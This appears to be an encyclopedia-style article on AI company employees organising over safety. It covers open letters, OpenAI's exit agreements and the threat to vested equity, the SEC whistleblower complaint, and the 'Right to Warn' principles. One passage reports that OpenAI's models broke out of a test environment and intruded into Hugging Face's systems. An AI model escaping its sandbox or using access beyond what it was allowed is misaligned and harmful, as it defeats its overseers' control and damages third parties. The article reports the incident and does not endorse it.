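# Employee Coalitions for Safety at AI Companies

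## Who the coalitions are and where their influence comes from

An employee safety coalition is a group of current or former staff of one or more AI companies who act together to change how companies or governments handle the risks of AI. Most members work or once worked at frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta, which develop the most capable general-purpose models. Their concerns range from military use of the models to systems that escape their developers' control. The groups tend to be loosely organized, and many are little more than the people who signed an open letter or the members of the group chat where it was written.

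Technology workers organised over the ethics of their products well before these coalitions formed. In 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage, and Google later announced that it would not renew the contract. Campaigning by AI company staff about the dangers of advanced AI took shape in June 2024 with the "Right to Warn" letter, whose signatories asked for the freedom to raise concerns about risk outside their companies. By September 2026 some AI workers were joking that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed, according to a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times.

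### What counts as a coalition

The definition requires joint action and an aim that concerns the risks of AI. Whistleblowing, an insider's disclosure of wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it, does not require joint action, so a lone whistleblower falls outside the definition. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about the whole industry. The decision was his own, but in practice the distinction between individual and joint action is small. One Anthropic employee wrote that Coxon had taken "the group chat public", and other staff began organising within days.

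A trade union differs from a safety coalition in its legal standing and its usual work. It represents workers to their employer and, once recognised, bargains over pay and conditions for everyone in the unit, including people with no view on AI risk. The law professor Kate Andrias points out in *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too* that US law obliges an employer to bargain only with its own employees, which suits AI badly because the work is spread across many firms. An open letter can collect signatures from employees of rival companies. Unions are also rare in this kind of work. Andrias puts membership at 6 per cent in the US private sector and 1.3 per cent in professional and technical services. A union can still be a safety coalition if safety is among its aims. UK staff of Google DeepMind, for example, decided to unionise in May 2026 partly because they objected to their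 employer supplying AI to militaries.

Outside campaign groups may want exactly what a coalition wants, but they cannot speak about the company from the inside. In 2025 OpenAI was trying to restructure so that its nonprofit parent would no longer control the business. KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises* described how more than 50 California labour and nonprofit organisations asked the state's attorney general to intervene. A group of former OpenAI employees appealed to the same official, as Fortune reported.

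The company's safety team tests models and works to reduce the danger from them. Management sets the team's tasks and can reassign its staff. A researcher on the team who tells a manager that a model is unsafe is doing her assigned work. If the manager ignores her and she and nine colleagues write to the board in response, they have formed a coalition, even if it lasts only briefly.

A group is harder to classify as an employee coalition when a company's chief executive has joined it. On 28 July 2026, staff of nearly a dozen companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could slow AI development if necessary. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories.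 Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies, and *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Zvi) reproduces OpenAI's endorsement.

The letter still counts as the work of an employee coalition for safety, because executives are staff and the signatories acted together on risk. Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that employees had been circulating it before it appeared, so it was probably more than a management effort presented as an employee one. But the signatories asked no company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Fortune that they did not want a pause and that the companies wanted the option of one later, with a third party's support. Staff and management were therefore lobbying a government together, and the letter's 1,200 signatures are poor evidence that employees can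 influence an employer that disagrees with them.

The other hard case is a group made up only of former staff. On 8 October 2026, Jasmine Wang, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed the week before, published a joint letter to the company. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they asked OpenAI to honour its commitment to embed third-party evaluators (outside organisations that test a company's models or examine its safety practices), to preserve its ability to monitor its models, and to keep its researchers' dialogue with outside experts open.

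Former employees count as coalition members because they can often speak when their old colleagues dare not. They have less leverage, though, because they cannot threaten to resign and their knowledge of the company gradually goes out of date. OpenAI answered the next day that it was already finalising contracts with outside assessors, in a statement that Financial Express printed in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. If that is accurate, the company was granting the researchers something it already planned to do.

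### What insiders know

Part of a coalition's influence comes from what its members know. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 open letter, argued that AI companies hold a great deal of non-public information about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how likely various harms are. It said that the companies had only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments and none to share it with civil society, so staff were among the few people who could hold the companies to account.

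An incident in July 2026 illustrates the gap. OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI had connected the activity to its own testing. But it took people with access to OpenAI's internal records to establish that the intruder was a model being tested.

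Employees' influence comes from their standing as experts as well as from private facts. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, describes AI researchers as an "epistemic community", political science's term for a network of experts with recognised competence in a field, shared beliefs about how it works and a common policy aim. Nuclear weapons scientists and strategists played this role in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Drawing on earlier work, Belfield says such communities can persuade governments when the issue is uncertain and in the news, and when the experts have access to decision-makers, respected data, more unity than their opponents and a chance to act before positions harden. He thought in 2020 that AI researchers met most of these conditions, but that their chance to influence policy might shrink as the subject became more political.

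Contracts restrict employees from disclosing private facts much more than from sharing expert judgement. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that he saw a greater than 10 per cent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade. His estimate revealed no secret, but no internal document could confirm it, and other experts are free to reject it. These contracts are probably one reason why many public letters contain opinions about risk but few contain new facts.

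### Why companies need their staff

The other source of influence is scarcity. Belfield borrows the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between "exit" (leaving) and "voice" (staying and trying to change things). Voice is more effective when exit is a credible threat. The usual measure of bargaining power is how much each side can hurt the other by refusing to agree and how well it can bear its own losses in the meantime.

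AI researchers looked strong on that measure in 2020. Specialists with little or no industry experience were earning $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and stock, replacements were hard to find, and a laboratory could not run with minimal staff. The size of the shortage was unclear because estimates of the worldwide talent pool ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000 people, but the pay showed that demand exceeded supply. Some researchers also acted on their objections. In a small survey of UK technology workers that Belfield cites, 16 per cent of those in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 per cent of all technology workers.

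Employers can feel this pressure before anyone resigns. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and campaigns for more of this kind of scrutiny, attributes part of its success to companies' fear that their staff will conclude "they're the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire talent. Wiblin is an advocate interpreting companies' motives, but his explanation fits the economics.

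The scarcity of AI researchers, which gives them bargaining power, may not last. Belfield expected universities to train more researchers and wondered whether a larger workforce would be as cohesive as one whose members had met at the same few conferences. He also noted that researchers would lose bargaining power if their work came to require less skill. In June 2026, Anthropic published research arguing that its Claude models already wrote the large majority of the code merged into its codebase. Research involves more than writing code, and the people who direct the models may for a while be more valuable than before. If the models take over that direction too, employees will have much less leverage when they threaten to quit.

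### The OpenAI staff letter of November 2023

The clearest example of employees using the threat of leaving as leverage had nothing to do with safety. On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. By Sunday, Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest backer, had offered to hire Altman, his co-founder Greg Brockman and any OpenAI employee who wanted to join them. On Monday, the staff sent the board a letter.

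Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduced the employees' letter when it had nearly 500 signatures. The signatories wrote that they might leave for Microsoft "imminently" unless the board appointed two new independent directors and then all resigned, and Altman and Brockman were reinstated. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* put the count at more than 700 of roughly 770 employees. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), a Financial Times report, gave the most precise figure, 747 of 770, or 97 per cent, by the end of Monday. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for Altman's dismissal as a director, also signed.

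Altman was back as chief executive by 22 November, but the staff did not get everything they wanted. Adam D'Angelo, one of the old directors, stayed on the board, and neither Altman nor Brockman immediately regained a seat.

The letter was about who should run OpenAI. It included one sentence of pride in the company's safety work but made no demands about safety. If anything, it worked against safety, because the staff used their power against a board that could remove a chief executive it did not trust, and one of the directors, Helen Toner, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. By the definition above, this employee coalition was not a safety coalition.

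The campaign to reinstate Altman somewhat overstates how much influence employees gain from having scarce skills. The signatories risked very little because Microsoft had offered each of them a job in the same field, under the same boss, while OpenAI stood to lose nearly everyone who knew how to build its product. Investors were pushing for the same outcome and exploring legal action, and the remaining senior managers sided with the staff. Toner also said that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman, which makes the 97 per cent figure a less reliable guide to what people privately thought. A safety campaign would have to achieve the same result against management, probably against investors too, and without a rival promising to hire the entire workforce.

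### Jobs, shares and secrets

Most of these employees work under American rules, and the ordinary terms of their employment weaken both knowledge and scarcity as sources of influence.

Employment in nearly all of the United States is at-will by default, meaning either side may end it at any time, for any reason or none, unless a contract or statute forbids that reason. Statutes forbid firing someone for their race, union organising or certain reports to the authorities, among other things, but the worker generally has to show that the forbidden reason was the real one. Korbak's account of his dismissal illustrates the difficulty. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that the cause was how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator, and put nothing in writing. OpenAI maintains that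 an investigation found breaches of its policies on sensitive information. Under the at-will rule alone, it does not have to prove this. In Britain, an employer needs a fair reason to dismiss someone who has completed a qualifying period, which matters for Google DeepMind's staff in London.

Equity complicates leaving because AI companies pay a large part of their compensation in shares or similar rights that employees earn, or "vest", in instalments, commonly over four years. Someone with a $4 million grant who leaves halfway through has about $2 million of vested equity and gives up the rest. At Google or Meta, she can sell her vested shares on the stock exchange. OpenAI and Anthropic were still private in September 2026, so their shares had no public market, and an employee could own valuable shares but lack the cash to buy a house.

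Staff usually sell their shares through a tender offer, an arranged sale in which investors or the company itself buy shares from staff at a set price. The company runs the sale and typically decides when it happens, who may take part and how much each person may sell. That gives an employer leverage over people who have left but still own shares. A tender offer can also shape what current staff want. In November 2023 Thrive Capital was about to lead a share purchase that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Altman's removal put the deal in doubt, so the employees who demanded his return had money as well as loyalty at stake. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to list on the stock market within a year of September 2026. A listing would reduce the employer's leverage by letting staff sell without waiting for a tender offer, though usually only after an initial period in which they may not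 sell.

Confidentiality agreements limit how employees can use what they know. New staff promise not to share the company's non-public information, and the promise normally continues after they leave. Belfield counted the widespread use of these agreements among the main weaknesses in technology workers' position. A non-disparagement clause goes further and forbids criticism of the company, even if it is true and reveals nothing confidential. In May 2024 a Vox investigation revealed that OpenAI had made departing employees choose between signing such a clause and risking their vested equity, as Engadget reported the following month.

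### Main events, 2018 to 2026

- April to June 2018: Google employees protest against Project Maven, and Google says that it will not renew the contract.
- November 2018: About 20,000 Google employees and contractors walk out over sexual harassment, a labour protest that Belfield credits with helping to end forced arbitration for full-time staff.
- 2021: The Alphabet Workers Union launches.
- November 2023: Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to leave unless the board resigns and reinstates Altman.
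- May 2024: Vox reveals OpenAI's exit agreements.
- June 2024: Current and former AI company staff publish the "Right to Warn" letter.
- 2025: Former OpenAI employees appeal to California's attorney general over the company's restructuring.
- April 2026: More than 600 Google employees ask their chief executive to refuse classified Pentagon work, as Andrias reports.
- May 2026: UK staff of Google DeepMind decide to unionise.
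- July 2026: OpenAI discloses that its models hacked Hugging Face; days later, staff across the industry publish "Pacing the Frontier".
- 8 September 2026: Coxon announces his resignation from Anthropic.
- 10 September 2026: Pamela Mishkin, formerly of OpenAI, announces the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, a group meant to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments.
- 8 October 2026: Three dismissed OpenAI safety researchers publish their joint letter.
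- 9 October 2026: OpenAI defends the dismissals and denies that they were about raising safety concerns.

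## Exit agreements and the threat to vested equity

OpenAI threatened departing staff with the loss of their vested equity unless they signed a contract that barred them for life from criticising the company. The journalist Kelsey Piper made the terms public in two articles for Vox. The first, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024), described the agreement on 17 May. The second, published on 22 May, reproduced key documents and named the executives who had signed them.

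### How the exit papers worked

The threat rested on documents that predated any resignation. OpenAI gave staff their equity as "units" administered by a holding company. Under the holding company's incorporation documents, a former employee who did not sign a "general release" within 60 days would lose her units, even vested ones. In a general release, a worker ordinarily agrees not to sue over anything that happened during the job, so new staff had little reason to expect it to contain much else.

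The release that OpenAI sent to departing employees was far broader. It required them never to criticise OpenAI or tell anyone that the agreement existed. They could lose their vested equity if they refused to sign, or if they signed and later broke the agreement.

In return, she got to keep her units. An employer that wants a departing employee's silence normally offers severance pay that she would not otherwise receive, but OpenAI was offering people equity they had already earned. Piper asked four experts in employment and labour law whether this was standard. One, the California attorney Chambord Benton-Hayes, called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

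Departing employees also had little time to decide whether to sign, and most did sign. The incorporation documents allowed 60 days, but in two cases that Vox reviewed, employees had only seven. One asked for another week and the other asked for two. OpenAI representatives objected, telling the second employee that not signing could affect his equity and that "we're just doing things by the book".

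When one former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI changed the threat in its papers from losing his units to being shut out of future tender offers, the main way to turn OpenAI equity into cash. A former employee shut out this way with $2 million of vested units would still own them on paper but could not sell them until OpenAI went public or relented. OpenAI could therefore say truthfully that it had never taken anyone's vested equity, while making that equity useless to its owner for years.

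The incorporation documents supported both threats. They gave the company complete discretion over who could take part in a tender offer, and another clause let it reduce the vested holdings of any employee it terminated to zero. Former staff told Piper that they were still nervous after OpenAI began to back down, because it could give up one of these powers and keep the others. An OpenAI spokesperson told her that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company did not expect this to change.

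### What each clause stopped people from saying

A confidentiality agreement and a non-disparagement clause restrict different kinds of speech, and former OpenAI employees could be bound by both. Suppose a former researcher wants to publish this sentence: "In March, the company's unreleased model failed two of its internal safety tests." A confidentiality agreement prohibits this because the test results are not public, and it would also prohibit reporting that the model had passed.

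Suppose a former employee writes, "Judging by what the company has published, I think its safety testing is careless." A non-disparagement clause prohibits this statement because it criticizes the company, even though a confidentiality agreement would allow it because it reveals no secret.

The ban on disclosing the agreement also made silence misleading. If a former employee says nothing critical about OpenAI, an outsider who does not know about the contract may reasonably conclude that she has no serious complaints. This matters most when the former employee goes on to evaluate AI models or advise a government on AI policy, as a number of former OpenAI employees did. More than 500 people may have signed such agreements, and outsiders had no way to tell which of them could speak freely.

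It is harder to say how much criticism the non-disparagement clause suppressed. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, signed about a year before the story broke. The Decoder quotes him as saying he did so "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity". Another signatory, who later worked at the evaluator METR, had assumed the clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. This person did not remember fear of financial penalties affecting any decision, and thought researchers were kept quiet more by ordinary confidentiality agreements and by the informal ways a company can make life difficult for its critics and their colleagues. That is plausible, since a former employee's most valuable criticism usually draws on what she saw at work, which confidentiality agreements already cover.

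### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher to forecast AI progress. He resigned in April 2024, telling his team he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as its systems approached human-level intelligence. He refused to sign the exit papers because he wanted to stay free to criticise OpenAI, though he was not yet sure what he would want to say.

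Kokotajlo said in a New York Times report carried by NZ Herald that his vested equity was worth roughly $1.7 million. TIME gives a figure of about $2 million; shares with no public market can't be valued exactly. He estimated that the equity was at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth. If it was worth $1.7 million and made up exactly 85 per cent, the family had $2 million with it and $300,000 without it.

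When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he believed he was giving up all of his vested equity, but he lost none of it. According to the encyclopedia entry *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*, OpenAI announced in May 2024 that it would not cancel anyone's vested equity, and Kokotajlo confirmed that month that he still had his. Early accounts that say he gave up the money reflect what he expected at the time rather than the outcome.

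By refusing to sign the exit agreement, Kokotajlo kept the right to give his opinion of OpenAI and to tell people what it had asked him to sign. The right to disclose the agreement may have mattered more, because anyone who had signed it would have breached it by confirming that it existed. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining the company, so he was not free to say everything he knew.

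His choice is also a poor guide to what most employees could do. He was prepared to lose nearly all his savings for criticisms he had not yet worked out, without knowing that the company would back down. If a rule protects only people willing to do that, few employees will become critics.

### The apology and the release of former staff

OpenAI first responded on 17 May, saying that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Altman apologised the next day. He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, said he had not known about it and should have, and called it one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running the company.

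The documents that Piper published on 22 May made it harder to accept that Altman had not known about the clauses. He had signed the incorporation documents on 10 April 2023, and they contained both the 60-day condition and the company's discretion over tender offers. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a separation letter that stated the condition in plain language, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement. Gizmodo reported that the papers suggested Altman did know. His signature is weak evidence of this, because chief executives sign long legal documents without reading them closely. But his claim is less convincing given that several senior executives had signed the terms, and OpenAI did not directly answer when Piper asked how the clauses had been included without his knowledge.

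Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. If so, OpenAI knew about the problem before the Vox report. But it had not yet told the people who had signed, and the full reversal came within a week of the report's publication.

On 23 May OpenAI sent former employees a memo saying it had not cancelled their vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. CNBC, which saw the memo, reported that the company also promised not to enforce non-disparagement terms or non-solicitation terms, which restrict former employees from recruiting their old colleagues. The standard exit papers would no longer include a non-disparagement clause.

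OpenAI did not release former employees whose non-disparagement agreements were mutual, meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) accordingly described the company as releasing "a majority" of past employees. OpenAI did not say who had mutual agreements. They were most likely senior people who negotiated their own exits, which is awkward because their criticism would carry the most weight.

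The release was also inconsistent. One person who had left in the company's nonprofit days received an email lifting the non-disparagement promise but not the promise to keep the agreement secret. Announcing the release would have revealed the agreement, so this person asked for permission to do so, and OpenAI gave it. Emails to people who left later said that the company did not intend to enforce the agreement at all. People who left before 2019 reportedly did not always receive a message but could get a release by asking. By early June 2024 only a handful of former employees had said publicly that they were free to speak, which left outsiders unsure how many had been released, although many of the others had probably just seen no reason to announce it.

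The May memo did not cover tender offers, and Piper argued that OpenAI should commit to letting everyone sell regardless of what they had signed or said. The following month, the company told staff that current and former employees could take part in its tender offers on equal terms.

### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

OpenAI had now dropped the terms voluntarily, but they may still have been illegal. In June 2024 one or more anonymous whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of investment markets. Their lawyers then wrote to its chair, Gary Gensler, on 1 July. The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* made the complaint public on 13 July. The newspaper had obtained the letter from the office of Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa who had long worked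 on whistleblower law.

The central legal claim concerned SEC Rule 21F-17(a), under which "no person may take any action to impede" someone from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement for that purpose, or threatening to, breaks the rule. A contract can itself be a violation if its wording would discourage an employee from contacting the SEC, so the agency does not have to show that the company punished anybody.

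The whistleblowers' lawyers objected to several terms:

- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for disclosures to the SEC, as Whistleblower Network News reported. Read literally, they forbade an employee to tell the regulator anything bad about OpenAI.
- Employees needed the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities, so a whistleblower would have had to identify herself to her employer first.
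- Employees gave up their right to whistleblower awards. The SEC pays these out of the penalties it collects, at 10 to 30 per cent of the money in cases where the sanctions exceed $1 million.
- The agreements were themselves secret, which made it risky to show them to a regulator who might find them unlawful.

Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from the law firm representing the whistleblowers, alleged that these terms blocked employees from raising concerns about AI safety with federal regulators. OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process.

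The investment regulator's rule could apply to OpenAI's employment contracts even though OpenAI was a private company. The rule applies to any "person", and private companies also sell securities to investors. Whistleblower Network News noted that the rules cover privately held companies as well as those on the New York Stock Exchange.

In September 2023, less than a year before the complaint about OpenAI's contracts, the SEC brought a case against Monolith Resources, a privately held energy technology company in Nebraska. Monolith's separation agreements expressly allowed former employees to report to government agencies but required some of them to waive any whistleblower award. The SEC treated the waiver alone as a violation because it removed a financial reason to come forward. Monolith settled for $225,000 without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested the SEC's reading.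 Still, if the complaint was accurate, OpenAI's contracts contained the same kind of waiver, along with terms that look more restrictive.

The Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* quotes Grassley as saying that OpenAI's policies appeared to have a "chilling effect" on whistleblowers. In August 2024, Grassley wrote to Altman asking for the company's current agreements and whether it had changed them. He also raised a report that OpenAI's safety team had rushed its tests of GPT-4o to meet a May launch date. Around the same time, Altman said publicly that OpenAI had in May voided the non-disparagement terms and its right to cancel vested equity.

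The complaint has no publicly known outcome. Stephen Kohn, one of the whistleblowers' lawyers, said in July 2024 that the SEC had responded to it, but the Washington Post could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation.

Even a successful case would have had a narrow effect. Rule 21F-17 protects communication with the SEC about securities law. It would protect an employee who told the agency that OpenAI had misled investors about its safety testing, but not one who told a newspaper that the testing was inadequate. A company could satisfy the rule by adding a sentence that exempts reports to regulators, and keep the rest of a lifelong ban on criticism.

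### Anthropic's severance terms

Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Anthropic presented itself as the more safety-conscious company. In mid-2024, a writer on the forum LessWrong said that Anthropic had also asked at least some departing staff to sign non-disparagement terms and keep them secret. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied there in July that the company had never tied such terms to vested equity, but had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States.

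McCandlish wrote that this routine use conflicted with the company's mission, and that Anthropic had been removing the terms from its standard agreements since the start of June. He said that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that the company would not enforce the clause against people who wanted to raise safety concerns. He regretted that some agreements had been unclear about whether people could disclose them. A former employee replied that his own agreement had clearly forbidden disclosure, and that Anthropic had since released him.

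A leaver who refused OpenAI's terms stood to lose most of her accumulated pay, whereas one who refused Anthropic's lost only severance pay that she had not yet earned. The secrecy, where it applied, did the same damage at both companies. Anthropic's promise not to enforce was also limited to safety. On a literal reading, someone who had signed earlier could warn that the company's models were dangerous but might still be barred from criticising its management, and critics of AI companies often want to do both.

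### The McLaren Macomb ruling

Severance agreements of this kind were already doubtful under American labour law before either company changed its terms. In February 2023 the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces workers' right to act together over their conditions, ruled against McLaren Macomb, a hospital in Michigan. The hospital had permanently laid off 11 workers and offered them severance pay in exchange for a promise not to disparage it or disclose the agreement. The Board held that an employer broke the law by offering terms this broad, whether or not anyone signed, because it was asking workers to give up rights the law guarantees.

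The ruling appears to cover much of what OpenAI asked of departing employees, but it would have helped only some of them. It generally does not protect supervisors, a group that includes many senior researchers who manage staff. Workers normally have six months to file a charge, and someone who obeys a secrecy clause may easily miss that deadline. The ruling protects speech connected with working conditions, and it is far from settled whether that includes warnings about how a model could harm the public.

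McLaren Macomb has since become a less secure precedent. A federal appeals court upheld the finding against the hospital in September 2024 but declined to decide whether the Board had been right to abandon its earlier, more permissive approach. In February 2025 the Board's acting general counsel, who decides which cases to prosecute, withdrew guidance based on a broad reading of the ruling, though he had no power to overturn the ruling itself. For most of 2025 the Board had too few members to decide cases. McLaren Macomb was still its precedent at the end of that year, but an employer could reasonably expect a future Board to narrow it.

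### Exit terms in 2025 and 2026

Companies rarely publish their exit agreements, so most of what outsiders know comes from leaks or former staff. The terms that surfaced after 2024 concern work and money more than criticism. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding some of its UK staff to non-compete clauses, which kept them from joining a rival for up to a year while the company kept paying them. These clauses do not forbid staff to speak, but a researcher who spends a year on her old employer's payroll has a reason to be tactful, and her knowledge of its models is a year old by the time the clause expires.

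Vested equity could still worry former OpenAI employees two years after the company promised not to cancel it. Fortune (2026) interviewed a former researcher named Ho in July, a day after he had started a company. His OpenAI equity was locked up, and he was "sort of stressing about what's going to happen to it" because it made up a huge proportion of his net worth. Ho did not describe any threat over what he might say. But like Kokotajlo in April 2024, he had most of his wealth in shares he could not freely sell, and someone in that position may well avoid antagonising the company even if no contract requires it.

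## The 2024 "Right to Warn" letter and its four principles

In May 2024 OpenAI promised its former staff that it would stop enforcing most of their non-disparagement agreements. The promise applied only to OpenAI and left its confidentiality agreements in place. On 4 June, less than two weeks later, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking the whole industry to go further. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* argues for letting insiders speak about risk and proposes four principles for AI companies to adopt. It makes no allegation against any named company.

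Eleven of the letter's 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. Five former employees signed by name: Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. Two other former employees and all four current ones signed anonymously. Ramana Kumar, who had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and had earlier been at Anthropic, also signed. Nanda was the only current employee of any company to give his name. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

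Little is public about how the group came together. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin organisation that supports insiders at AI companies, describes Kokotajlo and Ziegler as co-organisers in its case study *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, represented the group for free. He had approached Kokotajlo after Vox exposed the exit agreements.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected reactions to the letter that month in *OpenAI #8*, including Nanda's account of why he signed. Nanda said he had nothing to warn anyone about at either of his employers. He wanted to show that the demand applied to every company trying to build human-level AI, because such a company has to earn the public's trust.

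Other readers took the anonymous signatures as a sign that OpenAI's staff feared retaliation. They were probably right, but few current employees signed. The four who did equalled about 0.5 per cent of OpenAI's November 2023 workforce of roughly 770, whereas 97 per cent had signed the letter demanding Altman's return.

### The argument

The signatories' reasoning comes down to six premises:

1. Advanced AI carries serious risks, from deeper inequality and misinformation to a loss of control that could end in human extinction.
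2. AI companies know things about these risks that nobody outside them knows.
3. The companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and only weak duties to share what they know.
4. No government oversees them effectively.
5. Current and former staff are therefore among the few people who can hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements prevent them from speaking to anyone except the company itself.
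6. Ordinary whistleblower protection does not fill the gap, because it focuses on illegal activity and many of the risks are not yet regulated.

The signatories concluded that the companies should promise not to silence or punish staff who raise concerns about risk. But if companies can't be trusted to disclose dangers voluntarily, it is not clear why anyone should trust their voluntary promises to whistleblowers. Saunders, in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, answered that these were "principles, not laws", meant to guide both laws and company policies. He also thought that employees and the public should be able to tell whether a company was broadly keeping to them. Even if no court will enforce a public promise, it is useful because critics can measure the company against it.

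### Objections to the premises

Some prominent AI researchers reject the claim about catastrophic risk. The Decoder noted that Yann LeCun and others had accused the letter's endorsers of fearmongering. The signatories had prepared for this objection by quoting the companies themselves. OpenAI had written that it would "operate as if these risks are existential", and Google DeepMind that future models might take harmful actions "even without anyone intending so".

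These quotations make it hard for the companies to dismiss their employees as alarmists, though they don't prove that the danger is real. The argument doesn't depend on proof, because a fair chance that the risks are serious is reason enough to let the people who would see the first signs report them.

The claim about hidden information drew a sharper complaint that the signatories revealed so little of it. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) pointed out that Kokotajlo made only one specific allegation in the New York Times report that accompanied the letter. He said that, in the view of some employees, Microsoft had added a new GPT-4 model to Bing before testing it properly, which Microsoft denied. Platformer allowed that the signatories' contracts might explain why the charges felt thin, but people who knew nothing alarming would offer just as little detail,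 so the lack of detail is not evidence either way.

Hilton's defence of the letter rests on the lack of outside checks on OpenAI and does not depend on a hidden scandal. OpenAI had published a Preparedness Framework, its plan for testing models for dangerous abilities, which Hilton thought was well drafted. But the company was under heavy commercial pressure, and its testing teams might not get enough time to finish. Outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI was following the plan, and an employee who found that it was not could complain only to the company.

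The signatories did not believe that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" were enough to keep profit in check at AI companies. OpenAI, for instance, answered to a nonprofit board, but the board's failed attempt to remove Altman supports the signatories' view. A defender of the companies could point to such structures and argue that accidents are bad for business.

Later events support this. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported on a review by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI. The review found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. The institute is not neutral, but the commitments were public, so anyone can compare the old wording with the new.

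Of the six premises, the lack of effective government oversight has changed most since 2024. California has passed a law that protects some AI whistleblowers, and the European Union has opened a secure reporting tool under its AI Act. A company might now argue that worried employees should go to a regulator instead of the press.

The signatories had already partly conceded this by limiting their claim to the period in which "there is no effective government oversight". Better regulation would weaken the case for going public, but not the case for protecting people who report. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* (December 2025) argued that regulators can probably learn only from insiders whether companies apply their voluntary safety standards.

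Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, disputed that staff were being silenced. In his response to the signatories, he said that people at the leading companies had always been free to worry about AI risk in public, and did so "nonstop" with their leaders' support. He said they were only barred from sharing confidential information.

Achiam was describing opinions, while the signatories mostly had confidential facts in mind. Saunders gave the example of a company whose managers openly say in internal discussions that they don't care whether its AI systems make fair decisions. An employee could not repeat this outside the company, even though it reveals nothing about how the technology works.

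The last premise is too sweeping as a description of American whistleblower law. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* notes that New York protects workers who report a serious and specific risk to public health or safety. The premise is more accurate for California, where most of the leading AI companies are based. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* says that the state's general whistleblower statute does not protect people who disclose a serious public danger that violates no existing law.

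### What the four principles ask for

In his commentary, Saunders sorted the principles by the kind of information each would let an employee share. The table adds the audience the letter gives for each principle.

| Principle | Information covered, as Saunders reads it | Who may hear it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No ban on criticism over risk | Public information and personal opinions | Anyone |
| 2. An anonymous process | Confidential information related to a concern | The board, regulators and an independent organisation |
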